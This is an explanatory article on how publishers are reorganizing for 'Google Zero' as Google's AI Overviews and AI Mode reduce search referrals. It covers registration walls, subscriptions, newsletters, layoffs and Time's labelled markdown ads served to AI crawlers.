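# How publishers are reorganizing for "Google Zero" as AI Overviews cut search traffic

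## How search traffic paid publishers, and what "Google Zero" means

"Google Zero" is publishers' name for a future in which Google search sends their websites few readers or none. They are preparing for it because Google now answers many questions on its own results page, and fewer people click through to the sites behind the answers. In October 2026 the trade publication Digiday reported that The Verge, a technology news site, had reorganized its audience team to prepare. The team once concentrated on search rankings and viral posts. It now tries to turn casual visitors into regular readers, with specialists in newsletters, communities and audience data, according to Guaglione (2026), *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero*. USA Today had announced a new audience and production team a month earlier. By June, Time and the magazine company Condé Nast were already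 planning for a collapse in Google visits, according to Guaglione's *How publishers are modeling* (2026). In July VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, wrote that Axios, the news company he runs, was leaning on newsletters and events and working on how its articles show up inside chatbots. Digiday also found that more publishers were selling clients advice on how to appear in AI answers.

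### From a search to a payment

For most of the web's history, Google and publishers traded without a contract. Google uses a program called a crawler to fetch web pages, and stores copies in an index. When someone types a query, Google ranks the pages in the index and lists links to them. A click on an unpaid link is an organic click, and the visit that follows is a referral. Google doesn't pay for the copy or charge for the visit. On a panel covered by Fortune (2025), Matthew Prince called the Google of those years a "great patron" of the internet. Prince runs Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects pages for many websites. Publishers put a lot of work into search engine optimization (SEO), which means choosing subjects, headlines and page designs that Google will rank highly.

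The visit then earns money in several ways. Digiday's *WTF is 'Google Zero'?* lists ad impressions, subscriptions and affiliate sales, which are commissions that a site collects when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something. An ad typically pays as soon as the reader sees it, while a subscription takes longer. In *How to play the long game* (Patel, 2023), an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, New York Times chief executive Meredith Kopit Levien said that between 50 and 100 million people came to the Times in an average week, compared with 9.6 million subscribers, so most visitors were potential subscribers. She gave the example of someone who types "Wordle" into Google, lands on the Times' page for that word game, tries Spelling Bee, and discovers that it is for subscribers.

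Along the way, the Times tries to get visitors to register with an email address. About 15 million people were receiving its emails at the time. Some publishers require this step with a registration wall, a page that asks for an email address or a free account before the reader can go on. Registration lets the publisher reach the reader again without Google and also provides data. The Verge's newsroom analyst, for instance, compares what anonymous visitors, registered users and subscribers read.

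People in the business disagree about how valuable search visitors are. VandeHei rates them above casual visitors from X or Facebook because they arrive with a specific need. Patel suggested to Kopit Levien that their value is "almost always one-and-done", since so many go straight back to search for the next answer. These views are largely compatible. Someone looking for the best air purifier is close to spending money, which suits an affiliate link, but has no particular reason to return the next week, which makes it harder to sell them a subscription.

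A site's monthly income from Google search is N × c × v, where N is the number of times Google shows the site's links that month, c is the click-through rate (the share of those showings that end in a click), and v is the average income from a visit. With invented figures, 10 million showings at a click-through rate of 3% and 2 cents a visit bring in $6,000. If the rate drops to 2%, income falls to $4,000, even if the site's rankings stay the same. Publishers have no obvious place to make up the difference, because Google has about 90% of the global search market (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*).

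### What a searcher sees now

Google was answering some queries on the results page long before generative AI, using features such as weather boxes and dictionary definitions. A search that ends without the user clicking a link became known as a zero-click search. When a claim circulated that most Google searches ended this way, Google called the method behind it flawed and said it had sent more traffic to the open web every year since its founding.

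An AI Overview is a written summary, usually a few paragraphs or bullet points, that Google places above the organic links on some results pages. Google finds relevant pages in its search index, and a version of its Gemini language model writes an answer from them, with links to a handful of the sources. A publisher's article can therefore supply part of the answer without receiving a visit. The summary also pushes the organic links down the page, so even searchers who ignore it have to scroll farther to reach them.

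AI Mode replaces the list of links as the main result with a longer generated answer, and the searcher can ask follow-up questions, as in a chatbot. For a complicated question, Google's software splits the query into several narrower ones, runs them at the same time and writes one answer from all the results, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". The answer can therefore draw on pages that the searcher's own query would not have found, which might help an obscure site get cited. Query fan-out also replaces the five or six separate searches, each with its own list of links, that the same task used to take.

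Google previewed AI answers in search in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment. In May 2024 it renamed the feature AI Overviews and made it a standard part of search in the United States. The feature had reached more than 100 countries by early 2025, when it also began to appear in the European Union. Google has never shown an overview for every query, and it kept changing the rules for when one appears. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the experimental launch of AI Mode, a later feature, to March 2025. OODA Loop's *Publishers race to counter 'Google Zero' threat as AI changes search engines* says AI Mode reached Britain in late July of that year, after the United States.

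The largest change since then came in May 2026, at Google's annual developer conference. Google rebuilt search around AI Mode, with conversational follow-ups and software agents that watch the web for users, and called the result the biggest change to its search box in 25 years, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI search overhaul is great for Google and bad for everyone*. Google still shows links, and it now highlights articles from publications a user subscribes to in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. It has also added panels headed "Further Exploration" and "Expert Advice". Playwire, an advertising technology firm, expects in *Google's AI Overviews Update* that these panels could push traditional article links farther down. By October, publishers had a new setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, that let them remove their content from AI Overviews and AI Mode, according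 to *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?* (Wilson-Beales, 2026).

### Where the name came from

Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge and host of Decoder, raised the possibility of losing Google traffic before Google had previewed AI answers in search. In the March 2023 interview, he asked Kopit Levien what she would do if Google went away, "so now it's a zero for everybody". She replied, "Do you really believe that?" Patel said he had already lived through Yahoo and Facebook going away, and that the industry had little idea how critically it depended on Google. Much of his worry then was about platforms turning from text to video. By August, his main concern was AI. In his introduction to *Fandom runs some of the biggest communities on the internet*, an interview with the head of a company that hosts fan encyclopedias, Patel (2023) described Google as keeping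 more traffic for itself by answering questions.

The name "Google Zero" was in use by May 2024. The Verge's *Google's Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search and the future of the web*, an interview with Google's chief executive, opens with Patel telling listeners "I call it 'Google Zero'" and reminding them that they had heard about the idea a lot over the past year. In a May 30 episode, *Google Zero is here. Now what?* (2024), Patel defined it as the point at which Google's search engine "simply stops sending traffic" to other companies' sites. He said he had been talking about it for "the last year or two", which puts the coinage in 2023 or a little earlier. Digiday's explainer says 2024, probably because the phrase spread that year.

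Patel's guest on May 30 was Gisele Navarro, the managing editor of HouseFresh, a small site that reviews air purifiers. HouseFresh had lost much of its search traffic, and Navarro's evidence was largely that big publishers were gaming SEO and taking the rankings small sites used to hold. In the multiplication above, HouseFresh's N, the number of times Google showed its links, fell before AI Overviews could have lowered c much. So "Google Zero" covered more than AI summaries from early on, and a fall in a publisher's Google traffic doesn't by itself prove that an AI answer caused it.

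The meaning of "Google Zero" has since loosened, and some executives use zero as a planning assumption. "That's not a doomsday plan—it's a working scenario," Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine and website publisher Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), told The Rebooting, a newsletter on the media business. Its founder, Brian Morrissey, thought the term was a stretch but said all publishers had to plan for the scenario. Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, has told his teams to assume no search traffic from now on, which Decoder equates with Google Zero. Other publishers don't assume zero. An executive at a business publisher told Digiday that colleagues could not agree on when a zero-click future might arrive, and that the company forecasts its Google traffic from the trend of the past two years.

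Setting search traffic to zero tests whether a company could survive on its direct audience, meaning readers who come by homepage, app, newsletter or subscription. Extending a two-year trend instead estimates how much revenue the company must replace by next year, which may be much less than all of its revenue from search.

Still others use the name, or similar language, for the decline already under way. VandeHei wrote in July 2026 that Google "has basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios. The figure he cites, from the audience-measurement company Chartbeat, is a 34% fall in Google search traffic to publishers over a year. That is a painful loss, but it leaves about two-thirds of the traffic in place. The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone's bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) suggests that many newspaper executives have already been through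 the worst of the drop and may now be too gloomy. In practice, "Google Zero" mostly means too little search traffic to build a business on. That threshold varies by business, and a site that relies on affiliate links reaches it much sooner than the Times does.

### Replacement or discovery

Publishers predict that AI answers will replace visits to their pages, because a searcher satisfied by the summary has no need to visit its source. Google predicts that better answers will lead people to search more and help them find pages they would otherwise have missed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan frame the dispute in economic terms, as whether an AI Overview is a substitute for the publisher's page or a complement to it.

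The replacement argument is that AI summaries lower c, the share of showings that end in a click, and so reduce search income. Google argues that more searching would raise N, the number of showings, and that links inside the summary could win back some clicks. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also argued that v, the value of each visit, will rise. He told an interviewer that AI search delivers "higher quality referrals" because people are likelier to find what they want, as Search Engine Journal reported. Even if he is right about quality, a publisher could still lose a third of its clicks, and the remaining visits would then have to be worth 50% more each to make up the loss.

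Some precedent supports Google. News aggregators such as Google News prompted the same argument years ago, and most of the research that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review found that aggregators help readers discover publishers. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, traffic to Spanish publishers fell. But an aggregator mainly offers a headline and a link, so the reader has to click to get the story. An AI Overview can answer the reader's question without a click, so the Spanish result doesn't readily apply to it.

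The effect of AI summaries on traffic may depend heavily on the type of page. Wikipedia is a good test because there are reasons to expect either a loss or a gain in visits. Its articles are full of short factual statements that a summary can reproduce whole, which should make visits easy to replace. But it is also among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, which should help people discover it. The balance between these two effects is different for recipes, product reviews and investigations.

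Google's incentives are mixed too. It has placed advertising in AI Overviews, so it can earn money from searchers who never leave Google. But the summaries depend on published articles, and publishers may write fewer if they lose the income that pays for them. Pichai has answered worries about the web's health by pointing out that the number of pages Google can crawl grew 45% in two years. That figure doesn't measure visits, and more pages competing for the same clicks would leave each page with fewer.

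In May 2026 Patel asked Pichai about Lynch's instruction to plan for zero. Pichai said he was in no position to tell such a publisher what to think about its business, but when Patel asked whether he disagreed that Google would stop sending traffic to the web, he answered "Very much so" (Small, 2026, *Google's CEO Was Asked If Companies Should Plan for 'Zero' Search Traffic*). Google holds the click records that would do much to settle the argument. In 2024, when AI Overviews had just launched, Pichai avoided committing to publish their click-through rates (Search Engine Land, *Google CEO is 'empathetic' to content creators Search has wiped out*).

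## How publishers are changing their newsrooms and subscriptions

Publishers are changing how they work without waiting for Google's click records. In 2025 much of the effort still went into search. At a Digiday event that August, Ed Hyatt, who runs newsroom SEO at The Wall Street Journal, argued that ordinary SEO also works for AI systems such as ChatGPT, according to Guaglione's *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for ‘Google zero’* (2025). His team therefore kept working on page layout, structured content and loading speed. Because of query fan-out, in which one question becomes several searches, Hyatt also wanted articles to cover more of the related topics a reader might ask about. Beyond that, the Journal was still trying to "figure out" how to write for AI systems.

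Hyatt also complained of "doomerism" in the industry. He said that "not every click is equal" and that publishers should have been drawing people into their own products all along. It is easier to take that position at the Journal, which has sold digital subscriptions since the 1990s, than at a site that depends on advertising.

A year later, publishers were changing newsroom jobs as well as SEO technique. Digiday's *Publishers are rebuilding their newsrooms for the post-Google era* reports that in September 2026 Monica Richardson, a senior vice president at USA Today, told staff in a memo that their structure "was built for a different media landscape". She wrote that publishing more articles no longer brought in readers as it once had and that search traffic was under pressure. The company planned a team of 23 to 30 people under a new executive editor, which Richardson wanted in place within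 six to eight weeks. The team will centralize production, try to build readership in a few key coverage areas, and distribute work on other companies' platforms. USA Today is separately reformatting its articles for AI systems.

Richardson also warned of layoffs, and a spokesperson declined to tell Digiday how many people would lose their jobs. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the new team is an investment or a smaller replacement for the old one. It may be partly a way to save money, since the company's digital advertising revenue had just fallen 9.2% in a year, in part because of lower page views.

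Other newspapers have kept their search specialists and widened their jobs. Christine Liang led technical SEO at The New York Times for seven years and now oversees "AI and off-platform discovery." In October 2025, The Washington Post hired Kyle Sutton from an SEO job at the travel site The Points Guy as its first head of SEO and AI discovery. The Times has also divided part of its audience work between two people. Veronica de Souza leads efforts to deepen readers' engagement on the Times' own platforms, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times appoints new Audience deputy for on-platform* (2026). Meg Ely has the matching job for outside platforms, Editor and Publisher reported the same week.

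Nearly all of these accounts come from managers describing their own decisions in memos, LinkedIn posts and conference sessions. The managers choose which results to share, and they have no comparable newsroom that kept the old structure, so a good year after a reorganization might be due as much to a busy news cycle or a redesign as to the reorganization itself. Digiday, which publishes many of the accounts, also runs the conferences where some of the managers speak. The Verge and Axios have a further conflict of interest because they report on the decline of search while selling products that make more sense to buyers who believe search is declining.

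### The Verge's specialists

Esther Cohen, director of audience and subscriptions at The Verge, is in charge of the change there. She told Digiday's September 2026 summit that the site used to have content strategists and social media managers "doing a little bit of everything". Guaglione reported that it moved to narrower jobs over about two years. One person works on newsletters, attracting new readers and then moving them toward a subscription by email. Two others handle outside platforms and reader communities. The newsroom analyst works with editors on which stories and headlines do well.

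The Verge was already measuring reader loyalty before it reorganized the team. In 2023 it defined a loyal reader as someone who visits at least five times a month. Between January and September of that year, its total readership grew 15% and its loyal readership grew 62%, according to an Adweek article quoted by Roush (2023) in *How The Verge is getting loyal users with its redesign*. This growth followed a new homepage and came before AI Overviews and most of Cohen's restructuring, so it can't be evidence for the specialist team. For 2024 the company counted more than 55,000 "super users" who visited every day, according to Sciaudone in *Vox Media Leans Into Audience Engagement, Big Name Podcasts*. Daily visits are a stricter standard than the one used in 2023, so the two figures can't be used to show a trend.

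The Verge launched its subscription in December 2024. A year later, in *The Verge subscription turns one*, Patel (2025) told readers that the site had met its subscriber goals for 2025 and that 85% of subscribers were choosing annual plans. Shortly after launch, Sciaudone had put that share above 90%. Meeting the goals is hard to interpret without knowing how many subscribers they called for. It was also too early to tell how many annual subscribers would renew, because the earliest were only coming up for their first renewal as Patel was writing.

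Subscribers can also help a publisher sell advertising. AdExchanger's *The Verge Says Pubs Need To Get Real About Google’s Search Changes*, an interview with The Verge's publisher, Helen Havlak, describes how the site sells advertisers direct access to its logged-in readers through an ad marketplace called Concert. The Verge has also given users reasons to log in, such as being able to follow particular reporters and topics and receive a personalized daily email.

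Sources differ on who owns The Verge, but the evidence favors Penske Media, which publishes Variety and Rolling Stone. Penske announced in June that it had agreed to buy The Verge, Concert and several other Vox Media brands and put them in a new subsidiary, PMX. The announcement gave no closing date, but TheWrap's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* treats the purchase as done. Guaglione still called the site "Vox Media-owned" in October 2026, probably because the old name is still in use. Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's holding company, completed its purchase of New York Magazine, Vox and a podcast network in July, and runs those three businesses, without The Verge, as "Vox Media". Cohen's restructuring started well before the sale to Penske, so the new owner can't have prompted it.

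### From visitor to subscriber

A reader who arrives from Google is anonymous. Many sites use a meter, which counts the articles someone has read and shows a registration wall once they reach a set limit. Those who register get newsletters, and perhaps extra free articles or a homepage that reflects their interests. Some eventually subscribe, either to read a subscriber-only article or because they accept an offer sent by email.

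The number of new subscribers from a group of visitors is V × w × r × s, where V is the number of visitors, w is the share who reach the registration wall, r is the share of those who register, and s is the share of registered readers who subscribe within a year. The result is small compared with V because V is multiplied by three fractions.

Truitt and Ruane, consultants at Mather Economics, describe a publisher where about 30% of visitors reached the registration wall over twelve months and 3.14% of those registered. Digiday cites a benchmark report from Piano, which sells paywall software to more than 500 companies, showing that on average only 3% of registered users became paying subscribers in their first year. At these rates, out of 100,000 visitors, about 30,000 would reach the wall, 940 would register and 28 would subscribe.

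These rates come from different publishers, and both firms earn money by helping publishers convert readers, so 28 subscribers is only a rough estimate. The rate at the last step ranged from 0.5% to more than 12% among Piano's clients, which would give from 5 to more than 110 subscribers. Michael Silberman, Piano's head of strategy, stressed that collecting an email address does little unless the reader keeps getting something worthwhile in return.

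A fall in search traffic reduces V and every later figure that depends on it. If all 100,000 visitors came from Google and a third of them disappeared, the same rates would produce 19 subscribers instead of 28. Digiday (2026) quoted an anonymous executive at a closed session of its March 2026 summit, who said search brought the company traffic, memberships and registrations, "and that's how we get revenue". Someone who registers today may take a year to subscribe, so a publisher that loses search visitors in 2026 might not see the full effect on its subscription sales until 2027.

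Publishers are probably losing proportionally fewer subscribers than visits. AI Overviews are most likely to satisfy people who want one quick fact, and those people were never very likely to subscribe. A publisher could lose a third of its search visitors but a much smaller share of its future subscribers. To measure this, it would need to know where each subscriber first came from, which is difficult when people read on several devices before they register.

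Executives at the March session also doubted that their companies could make the switch quickly. One said everyone the company had hired in five years was tuned to Google and had "the wrong instincts for building a subscription business". Another expected the work to take two or three years. A third thought only a few brands were distinctive enough to charge every month, and that for most publishers subscriptions were "probably not a realistic answer". The executives spoke anonymously, which lets them be franker than they are on stage but means outsiders can't check their claims against their companies' figures.

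### The return of the registration wall

A publisher with fewer visitors can try to raise w, r or s. W is the easiest to change, because the publisher decides who sees the wall. In the example above, showing the wall to 45% of the remaining visitors instead of 30% would restore the original 28 subscribers if people kept registering at the same rate. This makes registration walls attractive now, but also risky, because the extra people who see the wall may be the least willing to register.

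404 Media, a technology news site, was requiring readers' email addresses by January 2024. Koebler's *We Need Your Email Address* (2024) lists the site's reasons, including AI companies' use of its work, the collapse of social networks and the need to pay its journalists. Hyperallergic, an art publication in Brooklyn, went further in September 2026 by adding a compulsory sign-in and articles for paying readers only. Schrader's *Hyperallergic adds paid-only articles and sign-in requirement* (2026) reports that the publication blamed AI scraping and falling income from ads and search. Hyperallergic had told readers in 2020 that it would not put its journalism behind a paywall.

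The Verge planned a more careful trial for late October 2026, in which a group of readers would meet a hard registration wall and could not use the site at all without an account. Cohen was interested in "lower converting but high traffic sources", Guaglione (2026) reported in *As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls*. She was considering showing the wall either to a percentage of all visitors or only to those arriving from particular sources.

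Choosing visitors at random would give The Verge better evidence than most publishers have for their walls. It could then measure the wall's effect by comparing later visits and subscriptions between visitors who got the wall and those who didn't. If it walls off only visitors from search, any difference may arise because people who search differ from other readers.

Project Syndicate, which publishes commentary by economists and politicians, passed 200,000 registered accounts while engagement stayed flat, its marketing manager Shirin Shity told a London conference covered in The Audiencers' *Project Syndicate’s registration strategy*. Its wall appeared straight after a reader's first article, so people who had followed a link from LinkedIn or another social network left before they knew what the site was for. Newsletter subscribers, who were among its keenest readers, also kept running into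 walls without warning. Shity said that a more open approach, with clearer messages to readers, improved both engagement and subscriptions. An early wall could also drive off visitors from Google, who, like those from LinkedIn, usually come for one article.

Michael Donohue, chief product officer at the international news site Rest of World, advised publishers not to judge a registration wall by the number of registrations alone, because traffic and the share of readers who reach the meter also change (quoted in Roush, 2026, *What Rest of World learned from a registration wall*). Suppose a site drops its meter and shows the wall to all 100,000 visitors, and only 1.5% register. Registrations rise from about 940 to 1,500, which looks like a success in a monthly report. But the wall now stops 98,500 people, up from about 29,000, and many of them would have seen ads.

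Audience growth can make a wall look more effective than it is. The Mather client's registered readership grew 5.8-fold in a year, but its anonymous readership also grew 1.7-fold, for reasons that Truitt and Ruane say had nothing to do with the wall. If registered readership would have grown 1.7-fold without the wall, then the wall accounts for a further increase of roughly 3.4-fold. Registered readers still made up only 4% of the online audience, up from 1%.

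Broadsheet, a city guide, introduced a registration wall in December 2025 and a full paywall on April 21, 2026. In The Audiencers' *Broadsheet’s path from reader to subscriber*, its director of reader revenue, Ross Wilmot, credits the registration wall with speeding up subscriptions. The sequence makes sense, since Broadsheet had four months to collect the addresses of likely customers before it had a subscription to sell them. But it never ran the paywall without the registration wall, so it has no earlier conversion rate to compare with the current one.

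### Newsletters, events and other platforms

Axios began as a newsletter company and depends less on registration walls. In *Axios ahead*, VandeHei (2026) sets out its plan for the next few years. He assumes that casual news readers will be satisfied with whatever AI selects for them, but argues that people who seek out news for their work or their community will want more reporting that humans have checked. He made four bets on that basis, none of which involves changing Axios memberships.

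One is a set of products for people with particular jobs, beginning with chief executives and the heads of finance, marketing, communications and operations. VandeHei reasons that people often tell a chatbot their job when they ask it something, so news should also be tailored to the reader's job. But a chatbot can tailor its answers to a finance chief too. Axios would therefore have to report things the chatbot couldn't get elsewhere, which may be why VandeHei emphasizes subject expertise and is adding narrow beats such as space defense.

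Another bet is local news. Axios has more than 100 local journalists and plans an AI system to follow government decisions, community data and coming events for them. VandeHei hopes the time saved will eventually let Axios hire reporters in hundreds or even thousands of communities. That is very ambitious, since many publishers have found local news hard to sustain.

Axios is also expanding its events and has begun experimenting with dinners and meetups. As evidence of demand, VandeHei says more than 1,300 readers recently had dinner with their neighbors in 40 cities and regions, an average of about 33 people in each place. Dinners of that size help Axios get to know subscribers, but they can't replace a search audience unless sponsors or guests pay a lot per head. The remaining bet is Axios Direct, which sells news feeds to businesses. VandeHei acknowledges that parts of the plan are controversial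 or rest on Axios's own assumptions. Time is reportedly preparing mainly through advertising, with sponsored text on the pages it serves to AI systems.

After years of building its business on free articles and Google visits, People Inc. is rolling out digital subscriptions, according to *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* (Tobitt, 2026). Google once supplied about two-thirds of the traffic to the company's main brands, but Tobitt reports that this share was down to about 21% by the second quarter of 2026. Neil Vogel, the chief executive, decided not to block Google's crawler for now because Google still sent enough readers to make blocking it a mistake.

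In September 2025, People Inc.'s chief business officer, Alysia Borsa, said newsletters, events and new products on its sites were central to its plans (Digiday, 2025). The company now sells advertisers packages that combine events, sponsorships, custom articles and social media posts. Over the year to mid-2026, visits to its core brands fell 22%, while revenue that doesn't depend on visits grew 16%, according to Digiday's *The post-traffic era of the open web is taking shape*. This is among the better results any publisher has disclosed. But much of that revenue, which includes social campaigns and licensing, comes from selling to companies, so its growth is little evidence of whether readers will pay.

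Wired, the technology magazine owned by Condé Nast, had more than 500,000 paying subscribers by June 2026 and was launching a forum-style app for them (Tobitt, 2026, *Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit*). An AI summary can repeat the facts in an article, but it's a poor substitute for a conversation with other Wired readers. The app might therefore help Wired keep subscribers even if it attracts few new ones.

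The Ringer, a sports and culture site, chose to launch a series of paywalled newsletters on Substack, a service that handles email and payments for writers. Defector's *Nobody Wants To Talk About Why The Ringer Is Pivoting To Substack* (October 2026) said such a move was not strange on its face, because AI was damaging website traffic and automated advertising now paid little. But the newsletters are weak evidence of a response to Google, since the headline suggests other motives and Defector is a competing sports site that sells its own subscriptions.

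Publishing on other companies' platforms can also recreate the dependence that publishers are trying to escape. Paul Bannister, the strategy chief at Raptive, which works with 6,000 independent publishers, told Digiday that a website is valuable because it's the only thing a publisher owns. One of the anonymous executives at the March summit had seen Facebook income halve overnight before it began to recover. Another was impressed by YouTube channels with a couple of hundred thousand subscribers and about 1,000 paying members, a rate of roughly 0.5% that the executive thought would be "incredible" on a news site. That is higher than the 0.03% of all visitors in the earlier example, but YouTube subscribers have already chosen to follow a channel. They are closer to registered readers, for whom Piano's average was 3%.

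### Business Insider and the layoffs

Business Insider has made some of the deepest cuts and is now seeking much of its growth outside its website. Christian Baesler, who became interim chief executive in June 2026 and permanent chief executive in August, said the company had not earned money from its audience elsewhere "in any meaningful way so far", according to Tobitt (2026), in *Non-website audience is focus of revenue growth for new Business Insider CEO*. Baesler knows the social media business well, having run Complex, a youth culture publisher, and served as chief operating officer of BuzzFeed. He also wants Business Insider to become essential to several professional groups, an idea similar to VandeHei's news by job title.

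Baesler has little choice, because US visits to the website more than halved in two years, to 30.9 million in June 2026. He said that building a large audience through Google, Facebook and other sources was "not a growing business in the future". By August he had announced a direction but had not yet announced any income from it.

In 2025 his predecessor, Barbara Peng, cut about 21% of the staff to help the publication "endure extreme traffic drops outside of our control", Simonetti and Blunt reported in the Wall Street Journal. Along with Richardson's memo at USA Today, this is one of the clearest cases of a publisher tying layoffs to lost traffic. Ten more people lost their jobs in May 2026, when the newsroom scaled back some coverage areas and refocused on others.

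Peng's explanation is plausible, but AI Overviews can account for only part of the decline. Simonetti and Blunt cite an estimate by the data firm Similarweb that organic search traffic to Business Insider fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search about two years into that period. The May 2026 layoffs were the company's fourth round in four years, which also suggests that its troubles began before AI Overviews.

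## Selling AI visibility and news feeds for machines

While Business Insider looks for readers away from its website, Time is trying to earn money from the bots that visit its own. On most days the site gets more traffic from bots than from people, chief operating officer Mark Howard said in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. Bots can't subscribe or buy products, so publishers need someone else to pay. Time and the Daily Mail want brands to pay for a place in AI answers. Axios charges companies for news that their own software can read, and USA Today Co. hopes AI companies will buy licenses.

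The brands want more AI visibility, which is how often and how favorably they appear in AI-generated answers. Marketers try to raise it through generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing content so that AI systems cite or draw on it more often.

### Time's pages for machines

In spring 2026, Time began offering brands a study of what AI assistants write about them, according to Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering*. Its partner Mobian, an advertising technology company, analyzes a brand's ads to identify the message the brand wants to convey. Mobian then generates up to 100 prompts for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity and records which pages their answers cite. Time scores how closely the answers match the brand's message and sells the brand articles and videos meant to close the gap.

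Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, said that 17% of the citations the company found for 750 brands were either off the brand's message or factually wrong. These are very different problems, since an accurate article about a product recall would be off message but useful to customers.

In May 2026 Time blocked AI bots by default but let about 70 bots on an allow list keep reading the site. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* says the list includes social platforms' crawlers and the automated systems that keep Time's own website running, as well as AI bots. Fewer than 70 AI services might therefore read an ad, although Howard's interviewers have since described the list as 70 AI agents, meaning programs that fetch and use web pages for an AI service or its users.

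A month later, Time began sending approved bots to a markdown version of each page, which is plain text without the regular page's images, layout and scripts. TollBit, which helps publishers manage AI bots, says the conversion cuts the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) by about 90% on average.

Time has sold ads on these pages since July 28, according to The Media Copilot's interview with Howard, *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The first buyers of these "agent ads" were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association. *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026) reported in June that Time was already making money from the machine version of its site, probably from ordinary branded articles, since the agent ads came a month later.

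Mobian makes each agent ad by turning the advertiser's brief into a set of questions and answers. It produces a PDF so people can review the text, and the advertiser approves it. Time sells one ad per markdown page and can target it by subject, date range or franchise, such as the Time100 lists, which attract a surge of bots when published. Howard said Time charges a premium but declined to give prices.

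The version of the TIME100 AI page that Time (2026) serves to bots has a line under the headline naming the bank Ally as "the sponsor and source of this material". The page then gives a description of Ally, two tables of facts, a list of brand statements, seven questions with answers, the same questions again in machine-readable code, and legal disclaimers. Time's own material comes last and consists of links to two articles.

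### Which bots get the ads

Time's readers can't see the ads. Vincent Schmalbach, a German software developer, found them by examining the versions of articles that Time delivers to crawlers, and The Register reproduced his result, according to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*.

Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, went further by requesting the same pages under the names of many different crawlers. Time's servers sent markdown to the OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity crawlers. About a quarter of the pages he pulled contained an ad, which made up 41% to 70% of the data on those pages. The servers refused the crawlers of Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive. Google's and Microsoft's search crawlers got the normal page without the ad.

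Impersonating a crawler is an imperfect test. Lane's first attempt suggested that Time was blocking several OpenAI and Anthropic bots, but he received the pages when he tried again with different software. Time's servers may also treat a real crawler differently from an imitation. If they do send Google's real crawler the normal page, though, the ads can't reach AI Overviews or AI Mode, which draw on Google's search index. Time's new product would then not affect the answers that publishers blame for their lost search traffic.

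### How Mobian scores an ad

Once an ad is running, Mobian asks AI search engines its questions and tracks scores for visibility, favorability and accuracy over time. The simplest visibility score is the share of answers that name the brand. If Mobian collected 500 answers and 200 named Ally, Ally's visibility would be 40%. Favorability measures how positive the answers are, and accuracy measures whether their facts are right.

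The choice of questions can easily make the ad look more effective than it is. One of Ally's questions, "What bank is built for life today?", is the bank's slogan turned into a question. Hardly anyone will ask it, and an assistant that searches for the phrase would probably find Ally without the ad. "What online banks have no ATM fees?" is a better test because customers do ask it and several banks compete to be the answer.

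Accuracy depends on who decides what counts as a fact. Every row in the ad's tables cites Ally or its website as the source, and one entry is "The only bank built for life today; a category of one". An assistant that repeated this would agree with the brand but tell the customer nothing useful.

### Perplexity's objection

Less than two weeks after the first reports, Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses Time's journalism, confirmed that it had blocked Time's ads for AI agents from influencing its search index. In Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*, its communications chief, Jesse Dwyer, warned that publishers using "deceptive advertising like markdown ads" risked a lower trust score in that index. Perplexity didn't answer questions about what it counts as deceptive or how the block works.

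Howard later told The Media Copilot that Time had met with Perplexity and shown it the markdown page and the normal page's source side by side. Time hadn't changed its position. Howard called the ads "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to an AI crawler. Goodhart argued that a model gets current facts from the brand and can use or ignore them, and that users get worse answers when a model has wrong information about brands.

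Time has a good case on labeling because it names the sponsor at the top of each ad, although no rule for this format required it to. But running these ads closely resembles cloaking, in which a site shows a search engine's crawler something different from what people see. Rob Derow of Boston Consulting Group had already warned Digiday that AI companies might treat the ads as cloaking and penalize the pages.

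The label also makes the ads easy to remove. Mobian puts a machine-readable tag at the start and end of each one, so an AI company could delete everything between the tags and keep the article. That would explain why Perplexity blocks the ads but, according to Howard, hasn't slowed its crawling. If OpenAI and Anthropic also blocked the ads, advertisers would have little left to buy. The threatened loss of trust could hurt Time more than the block, because Perplexity might also cite Time's journalism less.

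### Do the models store what they read?

Howard believes that an ad shown to an AI agent can still influence it after the visit. In Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*, he said agents often store what they scrape and can use it later without returning to the page. As evidence, he told The Media Copilot that some Time articles get more referrals from AI services than citations in AI answers. "You can't have more referrals than you have citations," he said, and concluded that the models must be storing the information.

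Time can record more referrals than citations, even though users can only click links that answers show. It counts referrals in its own traffic records, but its citation figures come from outside tools, which don't capture every private conversation. Suppose assistants show a link to an article in 10,000 answers and 1% of users click it. If a monitoring tool detects only 50 of those answers, Time will record 100 referrals and 50 citations, even if no model has memorized the article.

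Several other things could produce the same pattern. An assistant might list an article among suggested links that the tool doesn't count as citations. One user might share an answer with ten others who all click. People also return to old conversations, so a click in September may come from an answer given in August.

Some pages are probably stored too, though not necessarily in the model. A search service can fetch a page once, keep a copy in its index and cite it in thousands of answers, much as Google has always done. A tool that estimated citations from bot visits would miss nearly all such citations.

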